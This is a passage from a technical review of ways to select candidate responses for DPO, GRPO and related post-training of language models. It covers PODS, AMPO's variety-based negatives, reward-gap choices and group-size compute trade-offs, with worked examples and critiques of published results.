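n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).
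$$

This number is very sensitive to the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. So a pool of 200 could be far too large for one reward model and harmless for another.

Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare. They tested several reward models on tasks with checkable answers, and more candidates hurt only in code generation. The problem could be worse on open-ended prompts, because no checker can confirm the scores. *Less is More* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It reports that the pairs with the largest score gap under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another that performs about as well on benchmarks.

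Even so, random scoring errors don't explain the results of Xiao and colleagues well. If the top scores were the problem, replacing the highest-scored response with the one at μ + 2σ should have helped a lot. With 400 samples and the rejected response at μ − 2σ, it raised the win rate by only 1.6 points, while replacing the lowest-scored response as the rejected one raised it by seven. The lowest-scored responses also can't simply be average ones that were scored too low by chance, because rejecting an average response worked well. They probably share some distinctive feature, either a real defect or something the reward model wrongly penalizes.

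Theory also points away from the minimum. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives which rejected responses would lead DPO exactly to the ideal policy if the chosen ones were ordinary samples from the reference model. They should follow

$$
\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.
$$

With the ideal policy π* defined as before, this becomes π_ref(y) e^(−r), which gives more weight to low-reward responses but still includes many ordinary ones. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the mean reward under this distribution is s standard deviations below the overall mean. When s is 1, on a scale where a one-point advantage means winning 73% of comparisons, the typical rejected response is only one standard deviation below average. This result is only a guide for best-versus-worst selection, because the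 chosen responses there are not ordinary samples.

Other papers disagree about how much the rejected response matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) compares pairing the best response with the worst and pairing it with a random other one, and concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters more. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the policy can minimise the DPO loss just by making the rejected response extremely unlikely, so the rejected response can dominate training. The measurements by Xiao and colleagues fit both views, because the choice of rejected response hardly matters across a wide middle range, but a bad choice outside it harms the results.

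### Keeping the highest and lowest rewards

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers favours the opposite approach. PODS, the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps the m responses whose rewards have the greatest variance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 responses from 64, too many to check, but the subset with the greatest variance always consists of some of the highest-reward responses and some of the lowest.

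To see why, suppose a subset contains a response below the subset's mean reward but leaves out one that scored even lower. Swapping the two moves a reward further from the mean and can't reduce the variance. The same applies above the mean. Repeating such swaps eventually leaves only responses from the two ends of the ranking.

The program therefore only has to decide how many to take from each end. With m = 4 and the ten candidates above, there are five possibilities:

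| From the top | From the bottom | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | J, I, H, G | 392 |
| A | J, I, H | 950 |
| A, B | J, I | 1,148 |
| A, B, C | J | 1,179 |
| A, B, C, D | None | 62 |

The rule keeps only one low response because J's reward is so far from the rest. If J had scored 40, the rule would have kept two from each end. Sorting N rewards takes on the order of N log N steps. With running totals of the rewards and their squares, the program can then calculate each variance in a fixed number of steps, so the selection takes negligible time even for hundreds of candidates.

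GRPO then computes an advantage for each selected response. Xu and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation over the selected responses only, which gives A +0.82, B +0.47, C +0.41 and J −1.71, adding up to zero. If the mean and standard deviation came from all ten candidates, the four advantages would have a positive sum, and that version performed worse in their tests.

In a comparison of four selection rules for training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the GSM8K word problems, maximum variance did better than random selection, evenly spaced quantiles and top-m throughout training. Top-m gives no signal from a prompt when at least m answers are right and properly formatted, because all the selected rewards are then the same.

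The main experiments measured how quickly PODS reached 99% of the peak accuracy of ordinary GRPO:

| Model and task | GRPO trains on | PODS trains on | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K, one GPU | 16 of 16 | 16 of 64 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K, one GPU | 8 of 8 | 16 of 64 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH, one GPU | 16 of 16 | 8 of 32 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chemistry, one GPU | 16 of 16 | 16 of 64 | 1.8 |
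| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K, eight GPUs | 512 of 512 | 128 of 512 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K, eight GPUs | 512 of 512 | 128 of 512 | 1.7 |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging selection, because both methods generated the same number of responses and differed only in how many they trained on. Training on a quarter of the responses took about 60% as long to reach nearly the same accuracy. In the single-GPU runs, PODS also generated at least twice as many candidates as the baseline. The largest speed-up, 3.0, came from a run in which PODS also trained on twice as many responses per prompt as its baseline.

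In tests on the first of these setups, a pool of about 64 responses gave the best results for the time spent. Accuracy fell little as m shrank, until m reached four or fewer. Xu and colleagues recommend generating two to four times as many responses as the update uses.

An image-generation experiment also supports keeping both extremes. *ExploreNet* (2026) describes generating 16 images per prompt and training on eight of them. Keeping the four images with the highest rewards and the four with the lowest gave the best result on eight of nine measures. On GenEval2, which tests how well images match their prompts, this rule scored 0.46, compared with 0.39 for random selection and 0.26 for keeping the eight images with the most similar rewards. Each figure comes from one training run.

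### What selection does to the training distribution

PODS has limits that its developers acknowledge. They tested it only on tasks with checkable answers, and results may differ on open-ended dialogue. A team could also use the same compute for more prompts with fewer responses each. Although the current policy generates all the candidates, the selected subset doesn't follow the policy's distribution, so training becomes partly off-policy.

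For right-or-wrong rewards, the distortion has a simple form. Suppose a share p of the answers is right. Ignoring GRPO's clipping rule, training on the whole group gives an update of

$$
\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\right),
$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average gradients of the log-probability for right and wrong answers. With equal numbers of each, the factor in front becomes ½. When half the answers are right, nothing changes. When 90% are right, the factor rises from 0.3 to 0.5. On average the update points in the same direction, but prompts that the policy finds very easy or very hard count for more than they otherwise would.

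*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that for rewards of +1 and −1, the largest possible GRPO gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. An even split therefore allows the strongest signal, though a strong signal isn't necessarily useful. With graded rewards, selection can also change the direction of the update, because middle-ranked responses no longer contribute. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that selecting by reward can discard responses with useful information.

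Different reward sources probably explain why keeping the lowest-reward responses helps PODS but hurts best-versus-worst selection. A rule-based checker usually gives its lowest reward to ordinary wrong answers, and the pool may contain dozens of them. When a reward model scores 200 samples, the lowest score belongs to one unusual response. PODS's maximum-variance rule would also pick that response, so a team using PODS with a reward model might want to exclude the most extreme scores first. Neither set of experiments tested this.

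### How large should the gap be?

Best-versus-worst always takes the largest gap in reward. Several studies have instead asked which gap gives the best training pairs, with conflicting results.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had a 70-billion-parameter language model score responses from 0 to 9. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 pairs with small, moderate or large gaps between the two scores. Averaged over six benchmark suites, training on moderate gaps of 2 or 3 did 1.3 points better than training on gaps of 1, and 5.4 points better than training on gaps of 4 or more. The better response's absolute score mattered even more. With the mix of gaps held constant, training on pairs where that score was at least 8 did 9.35 points better than training on pairs where it was 6 or less.

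These two effects are hard to separate. Scores only go up to 9, so a gap of 4 or more means that the rejected response scored 5 or lower. Pairs with large gaps may have done badly because their rejected responses were poor. Many of the responses also came from other models, and responses from different models can differ more than samples from one policy.

A later study of self-play, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), found a much weaker effect. It varied the minimum gap from 1 to 5 in an iterative form of DPO that adds a stronger model's answer to the policy's own candidates, and the length-controlled win rate moved by no more than 2.4 points. An important difference is that a minimum gap of 1 still lets in pairs with much larger gaps, while He and colleagues kept the three ranges apart. Tsai and colleagues also ran each setting only once,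 so they could have missed small effects.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) is a clear exception to the case for moderate gaps. It deals with models that answer questions about images, and pairs with the largest reward gap gave the best overall score. The rewards came from checklists written for each task. A large gap on a detailed checklist may reflect real quality better than a large gap in a single overall rating.

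Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They compare the gap between a pair's reward-model scores with the gap the policy already shows in its own probabilities. A pair is most valuable when the reward gap is large and the policy's gap is small, because the policy then has the most left to learn. If two pairs both have a reward gap of 3, but the policy already separates one by 3 and the other by 0, only the second is worth training on. In their experiments, combining the two gaps picked better training data than using either alone, including among the policy's own responses.

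*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) likewise reports better results from selecting pairs by the policy's implicit reward gap than by the reward model's gap. Both methods take more compute than sorting scores because they require extra forward passes to compute log-probabilities. They also can't be used unchanged when the reference model is reset to the current policy at the start of each round, as in SPPO, because the DPO implicit reward gap is then zero for every pair. Selection would then require an older reference model or a measure that doesn't use one.

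Another option is to sample pairs at random, giving larger reward gaps a higher probability. *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting statistical rejection sampling, accepting a pair with probability exp((gap − largest gap)/β). Ge, Li and colleagues used it to teach an 8-billion-parameter model when to skip its written reasoning while handling requests for an online shop. The reward combined correctness with a penalty for long reasoning that was higher on easy requests. The full method cut output by up to 80% while keeping or improving the accuracy of the model's tool calls.

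Besides selection, the successful version needed a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. This term counteracts DPO's tendency to make both responses less likely. Without it, accuracy was 63.8% instead of 89.2%, and the model wrote out its reasoning every time.

Random selection doesn't remove the dependence on outliers either. In the ten-candidate example with β = 20, J would be the rejected response in about 70% of the accepted pairs, although it appears in only nine of the 45 possible pairs. A larger β would spread the selection more evenly, but it would also accept more pairs with hardly any difference in reward.

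## Does selecting for variety as well as reward work better?

Rules that select responses only by reward don't compare their content. If four of the 32 answers to a travel question recommend the same closed hotel, a reward model will probably give all four similar low scores, and a rule that keeps the lowest-scored responses may keep all of them. Gupta and colleagues designed AMPO to avoid this by also comparing what the responses say. In their tests, choosing varied bad responses worked slightly better than choosing the lowest-scored ones. But the experiments don't show that variety caused the improvement, and the theorem behind one of the selection rules doesn't support that explanation.

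Training on near-duplicates wastes compute because they change the policy in nearly the same way. Under the group loss, two identical bad responses with score s add e^s + e^s = e^(s + log 2) to the denominator, so training on both gives the same gradient as training on one copy with log 2 (about 0.69) added to its score. The second copy still needs its own forward and backward pass.

### How AMPO chooses its bad examples

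In AMPO's experiments, selection worked as follows:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 32 candidates per prompt at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random sampling is, and lower values give more similar responses.
2. A Skywork reward model scored every candidate.
3. A text encoder converted each candidate into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
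4. The candidate with the highest reward became the only positive, the response that training makes more likely.
5. A selection rule chose k of the other 31 as negatives, the responses that training makes less likely.
6. The policy trained on these k + 1 responses with the group loss.

The preprint doesn't specify k or name the text encoder. It compares three rules for step 5.

*AMPO-BottomK* takes the k lowest-scored candidates. It uses the embeddings only to break ties, picking the response least similar to those already chosen.

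*AMPO-Coreset* sorts the candidates into k groups with *k-means*, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with k centres, then repeats two steps until nothing changes: it assigns each candidate to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its group. AMPO-Coreset then takes the lowest-scored candidate from each group, so a moderately bad response can be selected if its group contains nothing worse.

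*Opt-Select* looks for k negatives that leave no bad candidate far from a chosen one. It minimises

$$
\text{Cost}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \min_{j \in S} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert, \qquad w_i = e^{\bar r - r_i}.
$$

S is the set of negatives, e_i is the embedding of candidate i, and r̄ is the mean reward of the candidates. The formula multiplies each candidate's distance to the nearest negative by a weight that is larger when the candidate's reward is low. This is a weighted version of the *k-medoids* problem, which is to find the k members of a set that best represent the rest.

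An integer-programming solver can find the best set exactly. Gupta and colleagues also describe a cheaper swap search:

1. Start with k random negatives.
2. Calculate the cost after every possible exchange of one chosen candidate for one unchosen candidate.
3. Make the exchange that lowers the cost most.
4. Repeat until no exchange lowers it.

### Ten candidates on a plane

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the rules differ. The next table gives invented positions to the ten candidates from the previous section. The weight formula uses their rewards divided by 100. Suppose the prompt asks for a weekend trip. A to C suggest hiking, D to F suggest a city, and G to J suggest the beach. J breaks off mid-sentence.

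| Candidate | Reward | Position | Opt-Select weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | (0, 8) | 0.73 |
| B | 80 | (2, 8) | 0.82 |
| C | 78 | (1, 8) | 0.84 |
| D | 70 | (8, 8) | 0.90 |
| E | 65 | (9, 8) | 0.95 |
| F | 60 | (7, 8) | 1.00 |
| G | 55 | (4, 1) | 1.05 |
| H | 50 | (5, 1) | 1.11 |
| I | 45 | (6, 1) | 1.16 |
| J | 5 | (5, 3) | 1.73 |

All three rules keep A as the positive. With k = 3, they choose these negatives:

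| Rule | Negatives | Their mean reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest three | H, I, J | 33 | 33.1 |
| Lowest in each cluster | C, F, J | 48 | 11.5 |
| Opt-Select | C, D, H | 66 | 9.2 |

The three responses with the lowest rewards are all beach trips, and H and I are very similar. The cluster rule takes one response from each group as a negative. But every response in the hiking group is good, so the rule makes C a negative even though C has the third-highest reward of the ten.

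Opt-Select also chooses C, and it leaves out J, the worst response. If the swap search starts from H, I and J, its first exchange replaces I with F and lowers the cost from 33.1 to 19.2. The next two replace J with C and F with D, lowering the cost to 10.0 and then 9.2. No further exchange lowers it. H represents the beach group better than J because it lies between G and I. The formula gives J extra weight, but not enough to make up for its position. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst possible response can have at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of the best.

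The code in the preprint's appendix differs slightly from the formula. It rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1 and leaves the positive out of the sum, but in this example it selects the same three negatives as the formula does.

These positions make the problem easy to see, and a larger k would leave more room for J. Still, both variety rules can penalize a good response just because it differs from the others. C is also next to A, so making C less likely could make responses like A less likely.

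The loss formula makes this worse. It pushes each negative down in proportion to e^{s_i}, and the score s_i includes the term α(r_i − r̄), so other things equal, negatives with higher reward are pushed down harder. If C and J had equal log-probabilities and α were 1, training would push C down about twice as hard as J. Reversing the sign of that term for negatives would correct this. So would using the general form of the group loss, which treats every selected response with above-average reward as a positive. In the example, C would then be a positive under both variety rules.

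### The results for Llama 3

The next table gives the published scores. Arena-Hard scores, like those for AlpacaEval 2, are the percentage of wins against a baseline model's answers, and MT-Bench scores are averages out of 10.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
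| Best versus worst | 47.6% | 44.7% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Best against the lowest k | 50.8% | 50.5% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Best against the lowest in each cluster | 52.4% | 52.1% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Best against Opt-Select's choice | 51.6% | 51.2% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

The cluster rule scores highest in every column. Opt-Select, which has the more elaborate theory, is second on three of the four measures and below the lowest-k rule on MT-Bench.

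Most of the improvement over the starting model comes from preference training in general, since best-versus-worst already gains 19 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Going from best-versus-worst to the lowest k adds another 3.2 points. However, the best-versus-worst run used SimPO, a pairwise loss, on two responses per prompt, while the AMPO runs used the group loss on k + 1 responses. The extra gain could come from the new loss, the additional responses, or relying less on a single worst response.

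The comparison between the lowest-k rule and the cluster rule is cleaner because both use the same loss and the same kind of group. The cluster rule scores 1.6 points higher on AlpacaEval, 4.1 higher on Arena-Hard and 0.01 higher on MT-Bench. If each question were a clear win or loss, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval's 805 questions and about 2.2 points on Arena-Hard's 500. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but not the variation between training runs, and the table has one figure per rule with no error bars. The Arena-Hard result is the best evidence for choosing varied negatives, but it needs repeating.

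Gupta and colleagues describe these results as state of the art, but AMPO's 52.4% is below the 53.7% in the SimPO paper. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reward models differed and the evaluations may have too. The untrained Llama model scored nearly five points higher in the AMPO tests than in those by Xiao and colleagues. SimPO's score ranged from 47.6% to 53.7% depending on the setup, so it is hard to call AMPO a clear advance on it.

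In the version published at ICML 2025, Gupta and colleagues report that AMPO also achieves state-of-the-art AlpacaEval results with a second model, Mistral 7B.

A further test varied the temperature from 0 to 1. Scores generally fell as it rose, but they fell less with the two variety rules than with best-versus-worst or the lowest k. The preprint presents this as a test of response sampling, but sampling the training candidates at a temperature of 0 would make no sense, because the policy would always choose the most probable token and all 32 candidates would be identical. The test more likely varied the temperature at which the trained models answered the benchmark questions. If so, it shows how robust those models are to temperature, but not whether selecting for variety matters more when the candidates are more varied.

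### Comparisons that would isolate variety

Gupta and colleagues didn't try training on all 32 responses, which would show whether selection loses or gains anything. They also didn't try choosing negatives at random, which already gives fairly varied sets. If k is 7 and ten of the 31 possible negatives share a fault, a random selection includes at least one of those ten about 96% of the time. If only three share a fault, that falls to 55%. The cluster rule therefore improves coverage mostly for rare faults, provided that k-means gives those faults a cluster of their own.

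Liu, Zhao and colleagues included a random baseline in their summarisation experiment, which made the effect of selection visible. AMPO's 52.4% has no such baseline, so it could come mostly from training on more than two responses.

The cluster rule also changes the rewards of the negatives, so comparing it with the lowest-k rule doesn't isolate variety either. Its negatives can't have a lower mean reward than the lowest k, and in the ten-candidate example their mean is 48 rather than 33. The cluster rule might do well only because it relies less on the lowest-scored responses, which made poor negatives in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, and the embeddings might contribute nothing.

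A control could separate the two explanations. Researchers could replace each negative that the cluster rule selects with another candidate that has nearly the same reward, chosen without using the embeddings. If training on these substitutes worked just as well, the benefit would come from the rewards, but if it worked less well, that would be good evidence that variety helps.

If k is 7, AMPO trains on four times as many responses as best-versus-worst, so it uses about four times as much training compute. A fair comparison would give the pairwise method the same compute by training it on more prompts or for more rounds. The experiments also used responses from the starting model only, so they don't show whether variety becomes more useful over several rounds of self-play, when a policy's answers may become more alike.

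### What the optimality theorem proves

Gupta and colleagues support Opt-Select with a theorem stating that the set of negatives with the lowest cost also gives the policy the highest possible expected reward. The policy in the theorem is a list of probabilities p_i for the N candidates, which add up to 1. Training sets the probability of every negative to zero. Other candidates must satisfy

$$
p_i \le L \min_{j \in S} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert,
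$$

where L is a constant. A candidate close to a negative therefore can't be very likely. This is a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast a quantity can change with distance. The highest-scored candidate is exempt from it.

Because of that exemption, the theorem gives almost no reason to prefer one set of negatives over another. Whatever the negatives are, the policy can put all its probability on the highest-scored candidate, which satisfies every condition and gives the highest reward available. The lowest-cost set therefore does maximise expected reward, as the theorem states, but so does every other set, including the highest-cost one.

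An example with three responses shows this. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and lie on a line in that order, one unit apart. With k = 1, the cost is 2.16 if B is the negative and 2.34 if C is, but a policy that always answers with A has an expected reward of 0.9 either way. The example contradicts the lemma, used in the proof, that any set with the highest achievable reward must also have the lowest cost. The proof includes the observation that the policy can put nearly all its probability on the top response, but not this conclusion.

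An obvious repair is to limit the top response's probability, so that the choice of negatives matters. But then the theorem can be false. In the same example, suppose A can have at most 60% of the probability and L is 0.5:

| Negative | Cost | Best possible policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.16 | A 60%, C 40% | 0.58 |
| C | 2.34 | A 60%, B 40% | 0.74 |

The lower-cost choice now gives the lower reward. Penalizing B forces the remaining probability onto C, which is worse.

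The appendix code, which leaves A out of the sum, would correctly choose C here. It fails if there is a fourth response, D, that is as bad as C and lies one unit from B and two from C. B is then between the two bad responses, so the code chooses B as the best representative. The policy again has to put 40% of its probability on bad responses, although penalizing either C or D would have let it use B instead.

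These failures occur because coverage and reward are different goals. The formula favors negatives that represent the whole group well, and the response that best represents a group is often ordinary rather than bad. Changing the formula so that only clearly bad responses need covering, and only they can be negatives, would avoid the failures. In the abstract of the ICML version, Gupta and colleagues still claim "guarantees of expected reward maximization".

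The preprint has two other theoretical results. The first is that swap search finds a set whose cost is at most five times the minimum, which doesn't help if the cost is a poor guide to reward. The second is a guarantee for the cluster rule that holds only if the responses fall into exactly k compact groups. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be too strict in practice. The guarantee also compares expected rewards between policies, so it has the same weakness when the top response is exempt.

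### Does penalizing one response affect its neighbours?

The idea behind the theorem is more plausible than the theorem itself. If making one response less likely also makes similar responses less likely, then a few well-spaced negatives can correct many different faults. Training normally generalises this way, so a policy that learns to avoid one condescending answer should become less likely to produce others like it.

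Experiments are needed to show how far the effect reaches and whether embedding distance predicts it. The theorem assumes that the negatives' probability falls to zero, but actual training only lowers it. The theorem also treats the N candidates as the only possible responses, but probability taken from the negatives can go to responses that nobody sampled, including bad ones.

Researchers could test the idea in AMPO's setup with little extra computation. Selection leaves many candidates unused, and their log-probabilities could be computed before and after training. If the log-probabilities of candidates close to a negative fell more than those of distant candidates with similar rewards, this would support selection by embedding. The measurements would also show whether negatives close to the positive make good responses less likely. The preprint doesn't report any such measurements.

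The result could depend heavily on the text encoder. Many encoders place texts about the same subject close together, so they may separate answers about hiking from answers about beaches better than they separate polite answers from condescending ones. For a prompt with only one sensible subject, the clusters might reflect format or length. In their plain-language summary, Gupta and colleagues say that varied responses help a model learn what makes an answer unclear, vague or subtly misleading. That requires an embedding that separates responses by those faults.

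### What variety costs

Selecting for variety takes little compute if the encoder is small. An encoder with 0.3 billion parameters needs about 10¹³ operations to embed 32 responses of 500 tokens, about 4% of the operations needed to generate them. Training on eight responses instead of 32 saves about 60 times as many operations as this embedding uses. An 8-billion-parameter encoder uses as many operations as generation does, which offsets 44% of the saving from training on fewer responses.

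Clustering and swap search add almost no computation. With 31 possible negatives and k = 7, each pass of the swap search tests only 168 exchanges. There are about 2.6 million possible sets, few enough for a computer to check them all, so the theory of approximate search matters little at this scale. It would be more useful with a much larger pool.

A team could avoid a separate encoder by using the internal states of a model that already processes the responses, such as the reward model. Its final states for each candidate require no extra computation, but they may measure variety poorly because training has shaped them to predict quality. Two very different bad answers could have similar states.

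*GEOALIGN* (2026) uses the policy's own states to choose responses for reinforcement learning. It pools the states for each response into one vector, for example by averaging, then pairs responses to the same prompt that have different rewards. Subtracting the worse response's vector from the better one's gives a direction of improvement, and the method scores how consistent these directions are. AMPO instead selects responses that lie far apart. The raw directions in *GEOALIGN* can also contain wording differences unrelated to the task, so the method includes a projection step to deal with them. AMPO's distances can have the same problem, because two responses can be worded very differently but share the same fault.

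*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* also uses varied negatives, in preference training for models that process both text and images. It contrasts the preferred image with several semantically different ones. It compares the prompt and candidate images using embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The loss uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings of several items. Its starting point differs from AMPO's, because earlier multimodal methods usually used a single negative, either made by a simple alteration or retrieved because it looked similar. Varied negatives may help more there than in self-play, where 32 independent samples from a policy already provide some variety.

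## How many candidates are worth generating for a given budget?

The first few candidates for a prompt add the most. If the rewards for a prompt roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of N candidates lies on average E_N standard deviations above the mean, with

$$
E_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx,
$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. This gives 1.16 for five candidates, 2.07 for 32 and 2.75 for 200.

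Each extra candidate takes the same amount of compute. In the running example, generating one takes 8 × 10¹² operations, and scoring it with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes another 8 × 10¹². The table shows the total compute for 60,000 prompts, including training on the best and worst candidate for each prompt.

| Candidates per prompt | Expected best, in standard deviations | Average gain per added candidate | Operations for the round |
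|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | – | 0.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.034 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.004 | 19.5 × 10¹⁹ |

Going from 5 to 32 candidates multiplies the operations by 4.4 and improves the best response by 0.91 standard deviations. Going from 32 to 200 multiplies the operations by another 5.8 but adds only another 0.68 standard deviations.

Real gains are smaller, partly because a policy's answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If 32 candidates consisted of eight sets of near-copies with equal rewards, the expected best would fall from 2.07 to 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the value for eight candidates. The relevant standard deviation is also that of rewards within a prompt, rather than across the dataset. If half of the reward variance in a dataset comes from differences in prompt difficulty, the expected best of 32 is only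 1.46 dataset standard deviations above its prompt's mean.

Errors in the reward model reduce the gain further. If scores and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation r, the top-scored candidate's true quality is r × E_N standard deviations above average. With r = 0.6, that is 1.24 for 32 candidates and 1.65 for 200. The two problems can compound. If a policy's answers become more alike over several rounds while the reward model's errors stay the same size, r falls and extra candidates help less.

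### More candidates or more prompts?

A team could spend the same compute on more prompts. Training on one pair takes 4.8 × 10¹³ operations, as many as generating and scoring three candidates. If generating and scoring one candidate counts as one unit of compute, a prompt with N candidates takes N + 3 units, which is 35 for N = 32 and eight for N = 5. The compute for 60,000 prompts with 32 candidates each would therefore cover 262,500 prompts with five each.

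If prompts were unlimited and the value of a pair were proportional to E_N, the best choice would be the N with the highest E_N/(N + 3). The ratio is 0.147 for four candidates, 0.145 for five, 0.129 for eight and 0.059 for 32. This very rough calculation supports the usual choice of about five. However, nobody has shown that a pair's value grows in proportion to the reward of its best response, and good prompts run out.

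When prompts run out, a team can return to the same ones with an updated policy. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GRPO on maths problems, keeping the total amount of training constant but repeating smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. A shortage of prompts is therefore a weaker argument for large groups than it first appears.

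Statistics also favours more prompts. Suppose training averages the gradients from Q prompts with N responses each. Let v_b be the gradient variance between prompts and v_w the variance between responses to the same prompt. If the total number of responses B = QN is fixed, the variance of the average is

$$
\frac{1}{Q}\left(v_b + \frac{v_w}{N}\right) = \frac{N v_b + v_w}{B},
$$

which is lowest for the smallest N. But this assumes that a response teaches the policy equally much in any group. In GRPO it doesn't, because a response contributes nothing unless another response in its group has a different reward.

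### The best group size rises with compute

The largest study of this trade-off comes from Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, who spent about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. They define the budget as the total number of responses sampled,

$$
C = Q \times N \times M,
$$

where Q is the number of problems per update, N the number of responses per problem and M the number of updates.

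Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of maths problems. The starting model solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most 6.25% of the time. The team varied Q from 32 to 1,024 and N from 8 to 2,048, excluding combinations that exceeded a maximum batch size. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, because a constant rate slowed the runs with large batches.

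For each group size N, a fitted curve related validation reward to compute C, and the best N at each budget was the one with the highest curve. Reward rose quickly and then levelled off with small groups, but rose more slowly and for longer with larger ones. The best N therefore increased with the budget until it levelled off, and an S-shaped curve fitted the relationship between log N and log C well. With 32 easy problems per update, the best N eventually reached 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better.

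The plateau depends on the model and the data. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best N levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. On two other models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, larger groups also did better at high budgets, but validation reward on easy problems levelled off or fell by N = 128. An N of 512 is therefore not a general recommendation. Two other reinforcement learning methods, PPO and CISPO, showed a similar trend.

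Large groups usually mean large batches, so the benefit could come from the batch size alone. To check this, Cheng and colleagues fixed the total number of responses per update and varied the number per problem, N, using fewer problems when N was larger. On the easy set, the best N still rose with longer training. Changing N shifted the validation reward by up to 9.2%, while changing the number of problems shifted it by only 1.9%.

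The pattern was much noisier on the hard set, where the corresponding figures were 3.1% and 2.2% and the best N rose and fell as training continued. The best N also levelled off earlier than on the easy set. Although hard problems need more attempts, large groups use many of those attempts on problems that the policy still can't solve. Smaller groups allow more updates on problems where it has begun to succeed.

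The right group size also depends on the goal. Larger groups helped most with solving hard problems at least once in four attempts, and with solving easy problems all four times. On problems that the starting model had failed 128 times in a row, larger groups raised the rate of solving a problem at least once, but the rate of solving it all four times was highest at a moderate group size of N = 64.

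### Why would larger groups help?

For a single problem, theory favours more updates over more responses per update. In a simplified model, Cheng and colleagues find that the remaining error after t updates is at most on the order of

$$
\frac{A}{N t} + \frac{B}{t},
$$

where A and B are constants. A larger N shrinks only the first term, while more updates shrink both.

They attribute the opposite result in their experiments to interference between problems, where an update that improves the answer to one problem can worsen the answer to another. At equal compute on the easy set, the policy trained with N = 8 solved many problems nearly always and some almost never. With N = 128, success rates were more even across problems. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that interference is the main cause.

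Another experiment bears directly on generating many candidates and training on few. Cheng and colleagues compared three versions of GRPO:

- generate 256 responses and train on all of them
- generate 64 and train on all of them
- generate 256, use them all to calculate the advantages, then train on a random 64

The first version reached the highest reward, and the third did about as well as the second. The extra 192 responses made the average reward more accurate, but this barely helped. Similarly, in SPPO, estimating win rates from five candidates instead of two barely changed the final score. Extra candidates therefore need to be used in the loss or improve the choice of those that are. Choosing at random wastes them, but this experiment is not evidence against choosing by reward.

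### Five responses against 64

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared group sizes of 5 and 64 answers per problem when training a 1-billion-parameter model with GRPO. To sort problems by difficulty, they first sampled 64 answers to each problem in a large collection of school-level maths questions. They classed problems with at least 16 correct answers as easy and those with at most eight as hard, then trained on 10,000 of each until validation accuracy stopped improving.

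Groups of five and groups of 64 reached similar peak accuracy on the GSM8K test. Groups of 64 needed fewer training examples, but groups of five needed much less computation to reach comparable accuracy. The advantage of small groups was largest on the hard problems when the test allowed eight attempts. It shrank as training went on, and by the end groups of 64 had matched or passed groups of five in some comparisons.

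Bansal and colleagues kept the learning rate and every other setting the same for all group sizes, which may have made training with the larger groups less efficient. A group of 64 makes each batch 12.8 times as large, so the square-root rule that Cheng and colleagues used would have made the learning rate about 3.6 times as high. At that rate, the runs with 64 responses might have needed fewer updates and less compute.

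### Two responses against sixteen

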